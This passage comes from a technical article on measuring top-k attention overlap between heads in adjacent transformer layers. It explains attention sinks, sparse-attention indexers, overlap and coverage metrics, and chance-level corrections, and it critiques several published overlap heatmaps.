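# Top-k Attention Overlap Between Heads in Adjacent Layers, and What It Says About Their Division of Labour

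## Attention heads, top-k positions and the idea of a head's role

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those lists through a series of layers to predict the next token. Attention lets one position in the text take in information from others, while the rest of the computation treats each position separately. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head gives most of its weight to a small number of positions.

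To measure top-k attention overlap, a researcher lists the k positions with the largest weights for one head, does the same for a head in the next layer, and counts how many positions the two lists share. Repeating this for many pairs of heads or layers gives a heatmap, where a bright cell means that two heads share many of their top-k positions. Whether they also do the same work depends on what each head does besides choosing positions.

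### One head at one position

An attention head reads its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original representation and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

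Take a single query position $t$, the position whose representation the head is about to update. The head multiplies the residual stream there, $x_t$, by a learned matrix to get a query. It also multiplies the stream at every available position $i$ (the earlier ones and $t$ itself) by two other matrices, which gives a key and a value for each:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

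The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d$, is the score of that position. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern at $t$. For example, if the five available positions have scores of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.82, 0.11, 0.04, 0.015 and 0.015. The top-k set for k = 2 contains the first two positions and accounts for 93% of the weight.

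The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the sum through an output matrix. The result goes into the residual stream at $t$, along with the outputs of all the other heads in the layer:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_t$$

In most models a small feed-forward network next processes each position separately, and then the following layer begins. (Real models also rescale the stream before each step, and they supply information about position, which is how a head can favour, say, the previous token.)

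The four matrices fall into two pairs. The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. Position $i$ contributes $W_O W_V x_i$ multiplied by its attention weight, so the product of $W_O$ and $W_V$, the value-output part, determines what the head outputs from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues treat the two parts as separable and use a thought experiment to show why. A model is run once while all its attention patterns are recorded, then run again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified, attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

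This split causes some odd errors in small models. In a one-layer model, a head that looks back from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were very common in the weights of their models.

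Routing is the movement of information from one position to another, and the attention pattern records it. A head's role is what it contributes to the model's output, which depends on both the attention pattern and the value-output part. For example, two heads with identical attention patterns could attend to the same noun, with one copying the word itself and the other copying only whether it is singular or plural.

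### Layers, head numbers and shared keys

Large models have many heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 layers of 32 heads for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models, and 126 layers of 128 heads for the 405B version, 16,128 in all. Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its index within the layer, such as "head 5 of layer 10". The index is just the head's position in the layer's weight matrices.

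All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and heads in the next layer read it after the earlier layer has added to it. So two heads in adjacent layers may read different information even when they attend to the same position. Their top-k sets don't show this difference because they list only positions, not the information at those positions.

Most recent models share keys and values between heads. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention to reduce memory traffic, because a model that generates text must reload the stored keys and values of all previous tokens at every step. Their method divides the query heads into groups, each with a single key head and a single value head. In a translation and summarisation model with eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.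 The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more extreme case, a model with 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so 16 query heads share each key-value head. Heads in a group can still attend to different positions, since their queries differ, and each has its own part of the output matrix. But they are less independent than heads with their own keys and values, and some studies compute one top-k set per group.

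### Why a few positions hold most of the weight

The softmax exponentiates scores, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset whose texts average about 2,300 tokens. The top 256 positions held 95% of the weight in almost all heads, except in layer 0, the first layer, where the weights were considerably flatter. When the researchers made the model ignore everything outside the top-k sets in every layer but layer 0, it kept nearly its full accuracy on a second question-answering dataset with 2.5% of the positions. A top-k set is therefore a fair summary of where most heads attend, at least beyond the first layer.

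Some of that weight does not reflect the content of the text. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere, very often on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B places almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt on the marker that opens the text. They also found that 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B give this marker at least 0.8 of their weight on average.

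One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B clearly shows how an attention sink can switch a head off. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, which is the sink. The marker's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the account that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to with the account that it holds information the model will use later. Barbero and colleagues argue for a version of the first. They think idle heads slow the blending of different tokens' representations, which would otherwise go too far in deep models. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through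 the model without the opening marker than with it. This is suggestive, but removing the marker can also damage a model badly in other ways. In small models that had always seen a marker in first position during training, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Attention sinks arise partly from the softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks across autoregressive language models, even small ones, but none in models of up to 1 billion parameters that replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights need not sum to 1. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the text, since they persist in sequences of random tokens, as *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes. The same paper found that the first token's weight in Llama-2-7B stays low in the initial layers and then rises sharply at around layer 2.

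Models also differ in how they form sinks and in how strong the sinks are. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the GPT-2 sink to three interacting components, each of which is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned gate on the attention output cuts the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%. Such a gate, which Qwen3-Next uses, lets a head write nothing without needing a sink. Two heads with a sink at the first token share that position in their top-k sets whatever else they do, which complicates comparisons between heads more in some models than in others.

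Many heads also give much of their weight to a local window, the last few or few hundred positions before the query. Some models build this limit into their architecture. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes OLMo3 as repeating three layers that attend only within a 4,096-token window, followed by one layer that attends to the whole text. Two heads with local windows will also overlap in their top-k positions, but that overlap is weak evidence of what either head writes.

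### Sparse attention and the indexer

Much of the data on overlap comes from engineers who want to reduce the computation attention requires. In ordinary attention, every position compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention lets each query use only a subset of positions. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from choosing that subset by fixed patterns, such as a window plus a few sinks, to learned selection.

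The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI introduced an influential learned version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small added module, the indexer, scores each earlier position $s$ for the query position $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s)$$

Here $j$ runs over the indexer's own few heads, $w_{t,j}$ is a weight computed from the query token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that the indexer's queries and keys come from projections separate from those of the main attention. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring positions. DeepSeek-AI first trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps to match the main attention weights summed over all heads, then trained the whole model to work with the selected positions.

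The indexer still has to score all preceding tokens in every layer, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that on long texts this becomes a significant share of the computation. Researchers measure overlap because most of that scoring is redundant if neighbouring layers pick nearly the same positions.

This origin affects what we can learn about heads from the measurements. In DeepSeek's design, all heads in a layer share one set of selected positions, so the overlap between two such sets compares two layers and averages over what their individual heads attend to. Other designs select positions at a finer level, such as MiniMax's sparse attention, which Tan and colleagues describe as giving each group of query heads its own selection.

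### Roles read from patterns

The habit of reading a head's job from where it looks is older than any of this engineering. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. They examined the 48 heads of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence and in which heads can look forward as well as back. They found three kinds of head:

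- Positional heads put their largest weight on one fixed relative position, in practice the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads pick out a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the relation's most common distance.
- One head in the first layer points to the rarest words in the sentence.

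The evidence for the syntactic heads was uneven. In one English-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the guess based on distance. For finding the adjective that modifies a noun, the figures were 74% and 72%. Several heads also appeared to track the same relation, an early hint that a role need not belong to a single head.

Voita and colleagues also attached a gate to each head's output and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so that training shut off the heads the model needed least. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone that the labelled roles matter to the output. However, the encoder kept training as heads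 were removed, so the remaining heads may have taken over some of their work.

Later work on BERT, a Google model that reads whole passages in both directions, made the labels look less clear-cut. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies each used their own criteria and relied on averages that a few unusual sentences could inflate. For each role, they defined the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to, then divided the head's mean attention weight on those tokens by its mean weight on all tokens. They gave a head the label only if a statistical test over 1,000 inputs showed that the average ratio exceeded 3. They tested each role separately, so a head could have several labels.

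Many heads had more than one role. Across four versions of BERT, each adapted to a different task, an average of 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, and one head in layer 7 had eight roles. Only about 9% of heads had none. Much of this overlap in roles occurs because grammatically related words tend to be close together. A head that attends to the word before a noun may be selecting adjectives or just the previous word, and both produce the same pattern on most sentences.

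A single attention pattern can fit more than one description of a head's role, even before we consider what the head writes. The same ambiguity applies to both heads when we compare their top-k sets, so two heads in adjacent layers that attend to the same positions may not do the same job.

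## How the overlap of top-k positions is measured

An overlap heatmap reduces the attention weights of a whole model to one number for each pair of heads or layers. That number depends on the measure and on earlier choices, such as whether to average the heads of a layer first, so the same model can produce quite different heatmaps.

### From attention weights to a heatmap

The basic procedure is as follows:

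1. Choose a set of texts and run the model on them.
2. Choose the query positions to examine in each text.
3. At each query position, record the weight that every head gives to every available position. To compare whole layers, average these weights over the heads of each layer.
4. Take the top-k set of each head or layer.
5. For each pair of heads or layers, compare the two sets from the same query position in the same text.
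6. Average the results over query positions and texts.
7. Draw the averages as a heatmap.

Researchers carry out these steps differently. *IndexCache* compares every pair of layers in a 47-layer model, with k = 2,048 and 768 texts of 200,000 tokens each, and takes the sets from the indexer's scores. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, used 20 question-answering samples of 8,192 tokens and only the last 2,048 query positions in each. They write in the caption of their heatmap that the sets come from the full attention weights, but in the main text that each layer ran its own indexer.

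Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, kept the heads separate. They took transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, and picked out the sentences in which the agent reasons about what to do. For each sentence, they recorded the 128 positions with the most attention weight for every head in every layer. Comparing heads is more informative than comparing whole layers, but it produces far more pairs to compare. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 head pairs for every two adjacent layers, and 31,744 across all its layers.

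### Four measures on one example

Suppose that ten positions are available at some query position, and that two layers, A and B, distribute their attention like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | .30 | .25 | .04 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .15 | .12 | .03 | .02 |
| Layer B | .60 | .20 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .02 | .02 | .01 | .01 |

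With k = 4, the top-k set of layer A is {1, 2, 7, 8} and that of layer B is {1, 2, 3, 4}. (The same formulas apply to two heads.)

**Set overlap** is the share of positions that the two sets have in common:

$$o = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

Here the sets share two positions out of four, so the overlap is 50%. Set overlap measures the extent to which two layers select the same positions. It does not account for the weights of those positions, so position 1, with a weight of 0.60 in layer B, counts as much as position 4, with 0.04.

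Some researchers use the **Jaccard index** instead, which divides the number of shared positions by the number of positions in either set. Two sets of size k with overlap o share ok positions and contain 2k − ok different positions between them, so

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

The Jaccard index in the example is 2/6, or 33%. For sets of equal size, it ranks pairs in the same order as set overlap, so it adds no information. Its values are lower than set overlap except at 0% and 100%, so a Jaccard index of 67% in one paper is equivalent to a set overlap of 80% in another.

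**Mass coverage** takes the weights into account. Deshmukh and colleagues wanted to know whether a later layer could work with positions that an earlier layer had already selected. They added up the weight that the later layer gives to the earlier layer's set, then divided it by the weight the later layer gives to its own set. If $b_i$ is the weight of position $i$ in layer B, the coverage of B by A's positions is

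$$c(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} b_i}{\sum_{i \in B} b_i}$$

Layer B gives 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.84 of its attention to A's set and 0.89 to its own, so the coverage is 0.84/0.89, or 94%. This is much higher than the set overlap of 50% because the two positions in B's set that are missing from A's hold very little of B's attention.

Coverage depends on the direction of the comparison. Layer A gives 0.63 of its attention to B's top-k set and 0.82 to its own, so B's positions cover only 77% of A. Heatmaps of coverage therefore need a stated direction, and Zan and colleagues plot only the half of the grid in which an earlier layer supplies positions to a later one. They also report the numerator alone, the share of the later layer's whole attention that falls on the earlier layer's positions (84% in the example). This share is close to coverage when the later layer's own top-k set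 holds nearly all its attention, but it is well below coverage when attention is flat, because even a perfect match then leaves much of the attention outside the set.

High coverage can also come from very few positions. In the example, positions 1 and 2 hold 0.80 of B's attention. The other eight hold 0.20 in total, so two of them drawn at random would add 0.05 on average. The other two positions in A's set, 7 and 8, add only 0.04. The coverage of 94% is therefore slightly lower than the average for a set made up of positions 1 and 2 plus two others drawn at random.

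**Jensen-Shannon divergence** does without top-k sets and compares all the weights. It measures how far each layer's weights lie from the average of the two layers:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \log_2 \frac{a_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \log_2 \frac{b_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{a_i + b_i}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical attention patterns and 1 for patterns with no positions in common. Layers A and B have a divergence of 0.11. If layer A's weights change to .60, .20, .02, .02, .02, .02, .05, .04, .02 and .01, its top-k set is still {1, 2, 7, 8}, so the set overlap is still 50% and A's positions still cover 94% of B. But the divergence falls to 0.016, because positions 1 and 2 now each get about the same weight in both layers.

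Several studies have used this divergence to compare heads or layers. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, computed it between pairs of heads for every word in a collection of texts and averaged over words. They also tried the correlation between two heads' weights and the size of the difference between their weight matrices. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the heads of each layer and selects the layer that diverges most from the final one, hypothesizing that this layer may correspond to a different stage of computation.

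Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, extended the divergence to all the heads of a layer at once. If $p_j$ is the attention pattern of head $j$ and $S$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of weights is, then for $H$ heads

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{layer}} = S\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} p_j\right) - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} S(p_j)$$

The value is high when each head concentrates on a few positions and those positions differ between heads. Correia and colleagues interpret a higher value as a sign that heads take on more distinct roles. However, the formula uses only attention weights, so it cannot detect differences in what the heads output.

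### The chance level

Two unrelated sets of positions will usually share some members. If set A is fixed and set B is k positions drawn at random from the n available, each position in A has a probability of k/n of also being in B. Since A also has k positions, the expected number of shared positions is k²/n. Dividing by k gives the chance level of the set overlap, k/n.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derived the same result for a problem in statistics. An algorithm that selects the most useful variables in a dataset may select different ones each time it runs, and the researcher wants to know how consistent the selections are. Kuncheva proposed to subtract the expected overlap from the observed overlap, then divide by the largest possible excess over chance:

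$$o_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{o - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The corrected value is 1 for identical sets, about 0 for unrelated sets and negative for sets that overlap less than expected by chance. For example, if two runs each select 3 variables out of 10 and agree on two, the raw overlap is 67% and the corrected value is 52%. When Kuncheva generated ten random sequences of variables and compared them at every set size, the corrected value stayed around zero, whereas the Jaccard index was higher for large sets. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes these two measures as apparently the most widely accepted for comparing top-k lists of variables.

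The correction changes the worked example a great deal. With k = 4 and n = 10, the chance level is 40%, so an overlap of 50% has a corrected value of only 17%. Two random sets of four would share at least two positions 55% of the time. The same 50% overlap is much more informative in a long text:

| k | Available positions | Chance level | Corrected value of a 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 17% |
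| 2,048 | 8,192 | 25% | 33% |
| 256 | 2,300 | 11% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 200,000 | 1.0% | 49% |
| 128 | 64,000 | 0.2% | 50% |

In these calculations, n is the number of positions available at the query position, which may be much smaller than the length of the text. At position 500 of a 2,300-token text, a set of 256 contains over half of everything available. At the first 256 positions, the set contains everything, so overlap and coverage are both exactly 1. If a researcher averages over all query positions in a text of length n, the chance level is approximately

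$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

For k = 256 and n = 2,300, the chance level averaged over all query positions is 36%, more than three times the 11% at the last position. Deshmukh and colleagues average their coverage scores over all query tokens in a prompt, and with texts of about this length, roughly a ninth of those scores equal 1 automatically. Zan and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the last quarter of each text, but the chance level there is still 25% to 33% for sets of 2,048 positions, the size their model normally uses.

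In very long texts, correcting for chance makes almost no difference, and an overlap above chance is a weak result. If two heads each select 128 of 64,000 positions and share only the opening marker and the last four tokens, their overlap is 3.9%, about twenty times the chance level. The formula for chance overlap assumes that every position is equally likely to be selected, which is never true of attention heads.

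The overlap also depends on k, even after the correction. In the worked example, the two layers have the same top-2 set, so their overlap is 100% at k = 2. It drops to 50% at k = 4 and must return to 100% at k = 10. Beyond the few strongest positions, weights are often so close that their order is nearly arbitrary. For instance, Layer B assigns a weight of 0.02 to each of positions 6, 7 and 8, so its top-7 set depends on how the software breaks ties. Plotting overlap against k is therefore more informative than reporting a single value.

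### Averaging over heads

Averaging the heads of a layer before taking the top-k set can hide how individual heads behave. Take two layers with two heads each, and four available positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | .60 | .30 | .06 | .04 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | .05 | .05 | .50 | .40 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | .05 | .05 | .50 | .40 |
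| Layer 2, head 2 | .60 | .30 | .06 | .04 |
| Average of either layer | .325 | .175 | .28 | .22 |

With k = 2, both averages have the top-k set {1, 3}, so the layers have an overlap of 100%. But the same-numbered heads have an overlap of 0%, since one selects {1, 2} and the other {3, 4}. No head in either layer has {1, 3} as its top-k set.

In this case the heads have only swapped places, so pairing them by similarity would find the match. But a match does not always exist. Suppose the two heads in layer 1 divide their attention equally over positions {1, 2} and {3, 4} respectively, and the two heads in layer 2 over {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both layers average 0.25 at every position, but each head shares only one of its two positions with any head in the other layer. Two layers can therefore have identical averages even when none of their heads match.

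Averaging also favours heads with concentrated attention, so a layer's top-k set describes some of its heads much better than others. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one distant name will almost certainly get that name into the set. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 positions gives each only 0.005 before averaging, and the set may include few of those positions.

When the averaging happens also matters. If several queries have to share one set, a researcher can average the query vectors and compute a single attention pattern, or compute a pattern for each query and average the patterns. Deshmukh and colleagues tried both on a question-answering dataset. Averaging the patterns preserved the model's accuracy even for large groups of queries, while averaging the query vectors reduced it as the groups grew. This is a reason to average after the softmax, although it does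 not solve the problem of swapped heads.

The alternative is to take a top-k set for each head and summarise the comparisons afterwards, which requires a rule for pairing heads. Wu and colleagues compared each head with every head in the other layer, kept the most similar one, and averaged these best matches over the layer. Keeping the best match raises the overlap expected by chance, because one of many random sets will match unusually well. With k = 256 and n = 2,300, random sets overlap by 11% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The best of 32 random sets would overlap by about 15%. The increase is proportionally larger when k is small.

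### Averaging over query positions

A researcher can compare the top-k sets at every query position and average the overlaps, or average the attention weights over many query positions first and take a single top-k set per head. Li and colleagues used the second method, averaging each head's weights over all tokens of a sentence before selecting the top 128 positions.

Averaging attention over query positions before taking the top k can make different heads look alike. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the token before that. Their top-1 sets never overlap at any single query position. But over a sentence that occupies positions 101 to 120, the first head attends to positions 100 to 119 and the second to positions 99 to 118, so their averaged top-20 sets share 19 positions, an overlap of 95%. The averaged sets correctly show that both heads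 attend within the sentence, but not that they attend to different tokens at each query position.

Averaging the results instead preserves this distinction but can hide rare failures. If layer A's positions cover 100% of layer B's attention at 99 query positions and 20% at one, the mean is 99.2%. That one position may be where the model has to retrieve the answer to a question. Deshmukh and colleagues used the mean for their heatmap, but when choosing anchor layers they took the lowest coverage in each prompt, with k = 64 rather than 256, and found that this made the choice more robust.

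They also multiplied each score by the importance of the layer receiving the positions, which they measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the input and output of its attention. A layer gets a low weight if attention hardly changes the direction of its representations. This makes sense for choosing anchor layers, but a heatmap of the weighted scores would no longer show similarity alone, because a low score could mean either that two layers select different positions or that attention in one of them has little effect.

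Neither the mean nor the minimum shows which positions two layers disagree on. *IndexCache* notes that set overlap measures only how many positions differ, and that a few of these may be critical.

### Sinks and local windows

Attention sinks strongly affect the measures that use weights. Suppose that two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.2 to one other position, which differs between the heads. With k = 2, their set overlap is 50%, the mass coverage is 80%, and the divergence is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researcher removes the first token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the overlap and coverage fall to 0 and the divergence rises to 1. Barbero and colleagues found many heads like these in the Llama 3.1 models.

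For set overlap with a large k, a single sink matters little because it is only one position out of hundreds. The local window matters much more. Suppose two heads' top-256 sets in a text of 2,300 tokens both contain the first 4 tokens and the last 128. If the sets share 154 positions in total, their overlap is 60%, or 55% after correction for chance. Without the first 4 and last 128 tokens, each set has 124 positions left, of which they share 22, or 18%. The chance level for these remaining positions is 6%, so the corrected overlap is only 13%.

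Real models concentrate their attention in this way. Zan and colleagues found that the sink and the local window together held about 83% of the weight in a model with full attention, averaged over layers. They then built a sparse version that attends to 2,048 positions. These always include the first 16 tokens and the last 1,024, so the indexer chooses only about half. The fixed positions alone make any two layers overlap by about 50%, whatever their indexers select.

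A researcher can remove these positions from the existing top-k sets, which leaves smaller sets that may differ in size between heads. Or the researcher can exclude them first and take a new top-k set from the remaining positions. This keeps k constant but reaches further down the ranking, where weights are small and the order is less reliable. With either method, the heatmap can't show whether two heads with local roles agree, such as heads that attend to the previous token, because it leaves out the window that matters for them. It is therefore best to publish the heatmap both with and without these positions.

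### Controls for a heatmap

A heatmap should at least come with its chance level, calculated for the query positions used, but published comparisons do not always include one. Li and colleagues interpret high overlap between heads or layers as a sign of reduced functional differentiation, but their methods appendix gives no overlap formula, chance level or rule for pairing heads, and does not mention removing sinks. Their contexts are long, with tool descriptions alone approaching 64,000 tokens, so chance overlap (k/n) is unlikely to explain much of the overlap, though sinks and local windows could explain more.

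Random head pairing is a stricter test than k/n. To test whether same-numbered heads correspond, a researcher can pair each head of layer 10 with a randomly chosen head of layer 11, measure the overlap, and repeat this with many random pairings. Random pairs share the same text, sinks and local window, so their overlap shows how much is common to the whole layer. If same-numbered heads do not overlap more than random pairs, their numbering does not indicate which heads belong together. For heads paired by best match, the researcher should choose the pairs on one set of texts and measure their overlap on another, because measuring it on the texts used to choose them would inflate the result.

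Another useful baseline is the overlap between one head's top-k set on one text and the other head's top-k set on a different text, at the same query position. This overlap comes from position alone, for instance from a sink at the first token or a shared preference for recent tokens. Subtracting it from the ordinary overlap gives an estimate of how much the two heads respond to the same content. Unlike removing a fixed window, this method does not require choosing where the window ends.

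Studies should also report how much their results vary across texts. Query positions in the same text are not independent, because they share most of their available positions. The 20 samples used by Zan and colleagues provide 40,960 query positions, but for estimating uncertainty they are closer to 20 observations. One of their plots shows a range around the mean, but this is the range across pairs of layers at a given distance, not across texts. Wu and colleagues repeated a comparison of layers on a second collection of English texts and obtained very similar heatmaps. However, they compared the layers' representations, and attention weights may vary more between kinds of text.

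They also compared representations in trained models with those in copies that had random weights. Layers within an untrained model were highly similar to each other, even though the model had learned nothing for its layers to divide between them. The same control would be easy to run for top-k sets and would show how much of the overlap between adjacent layers comes from the architecture rather than from training.

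## What overlap heatmaps show in trained language models

In models with ordinary attention, published overlap heatmaps agree that neighbouring layers have more of their top-k positions in common than distant layers do. The figures for neighbouring layers still range from 57% to over 98%, and only one of the four studies below compares individual heads:

| Study | Model | Texts | k | Unit compared | Nearby layers |
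|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Question answering, about 2,300 tokens | 256 | Layers (average of heads) | Coverage above 98% for most pairs |
| *IndexCache* | 30B model with sparse attention | 200,000 tokens | 2,048 | Layers (one indexer each) | Set overlap of 70–100% |
| Zan and colleagues | LongCat-Flash-Lite | Question answering, 8,192 tokens | Probably 2,048 | Layers | Set overlap of 57.4%, coverage of 93.2% |
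| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next | Agent transcripts, often over 64,000 tokens | 128 | Heads | Plots without quoted values |

### Three maps of neighbouring layers

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Deshmukh and colleagues found mass coverage above 98% for most nearby pairs of layers. For example, the top 256 positions of layer 16 covered 99% of the attention that layers 17 and 18 gave to their own top 256. Coverage generally fell with the distance between layers.

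These values are far above chance, since 256 random positions out of 2,300 would receive about 11% of a layer's attention. Leaving out the early query positions, whose coverage is automatically 1, would lower a mean of 98% by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Attention sinks are a bigger concern. Based on the heads that Barbero and colleagues counted, the opening marker alone must receive at least 37% of this model's attention on average, so nearly every layer's top-k set will include it. Deshmukh and colleagues did not report coverage without the marker, so their map does not show how closely the layers match on the rest of the text.

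*IndexCache* reports that adjacent layers in a 47-layer model shared 70% to 100% of their selected positions. At 70%, about 614 of the 2,048 positions each layer selects are missing from the other's selection. The heatmap also shows blocks of layers that all overlap strongly with each other, such as layers 3 to 5, 6 to 8, 17 to 30 and 31 to 36. Overlap drops faster between blocks than within them, so a few transitional layers change the selection a great deal. Early layers overlap with late layers by at most 40%.

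The paper describes early and late layers as attending to "fundamentally different token subsets", which is a little strong. Random sets would overlap by only about 6% on average over all query positions. Two layers with a 40% overlap therefore have a lot in common, although much of that overlap may come from attention sinks and recent tokens, which the heatmap does not show separately.

They also suggest that the model's layers form functional blocks. The map is good evidence that the layers in a block select similar positions, but much weaker evidence about their function. Layers 17 to 30 make up nearly a third of the model, and each adds to the residual stream that the next one reads. If selecting similar positions meant doing similar work, these layers would largely be repeating one another's work.

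Zan and colleagues' map is the most informative of the three because they report both set overlap and coverage for the same layers. They studied LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan with 28 attention layers of 32 heads each. On average, adjacent layers had a set overlap of 57.4%, but the earlier layer's top-k positions received 93.2% of the later layer's attention. For the worst pairs, coverage dropped noticeably once the layers were more than four apart.

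The paper does not give k for this map. If k was 2,048, its default elsewhere, the chance level would be about 29% and the corrected overlap about 40%. If k was 1,024, these figures would be 14% and 50%.

According to the caption, the sets came from full attention weights, but according to the main text, they came from indexers. The caption is more likely to be right, because the paper describes the model as the full-attention version, which would have an indexer only if the researchers had added one. If indexers did select the positions, some of the disagreement between layers could be indexer error.

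The coverage of 93.2% is less impressive when compared with that of a partly random set. The share of attention on sinks and the recent window levels off at about 83% once the query position is beyond about 5,000 tokens. Suppose that all of it falls on the first 16 tokens and the last 1,024, which the sparse version of the model always includes. Those 1,040 positions plus 1,008 others chosen at random would then cover about 86% of a typical layer's attention. The real sets close only about half of the gap between 86% and 100%.

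Sinks and recent tokens explain the set overlap less well. If every top-k set contained all 1,040 of these positions, an overlap of 57.4% would mean that adjacent layers share only 13% of their other positions, which is implausible because chance alone would give 17%. The sets therefore probably leave out many recent tokens. Some tokens in the window must hold very little weight, even though the window holds a lot in total.

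### Why 57%, 70–100% and 98% need not conflict

Part of the difference comes from the measures. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, an overlap of 57.4% means that about 870 of the 2,048 positions in the later layer's set are missing from the earlier layer's set (again assuming k = 2,048). But all the positions outside the earlier layer's set together receive only 6.8% of the later layer's attention, so the missing ones receive at most 0.008% each on average. If the later layer spread its attention evenly over the roughly 7,200 available positions, each would receive 0.014%. The two sets therefore differ mostly in positions that receive less attention than the average token.

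The figure to compare with Llama's 98% is therefore 93.2%, not 57.4%. The remaining gap is small, and part of it may arise because Deshmukh and colleagues' formula includes a denominator that Zan and colleagues leave out.

The 57.4% and the 70–100% are both set overlaps, so the gap between them needs another explanation. The most likely one is the share of the text that each set covers. A set of 2,048 positions is 25% to 33% of the positions available to the queries Zan and colleagues used, but only about 1% of a 200,000-token text. A set that covers a quarter of the text must include many positions with tiny, nearly equal weights, which slight differences between layers can reorder. A set that covers 1% is more likely to consist of positions whose weights clearly stand out.

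Indexers could also raise the overlap in *IndexCache*. An indexer may produce a simpler ranking than the attention it imitates, and the layers may have adapted to similar selections during training. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to plot set overlap and coverage against k for the same model with and without an indexer.

### What a map of layers shows about heads

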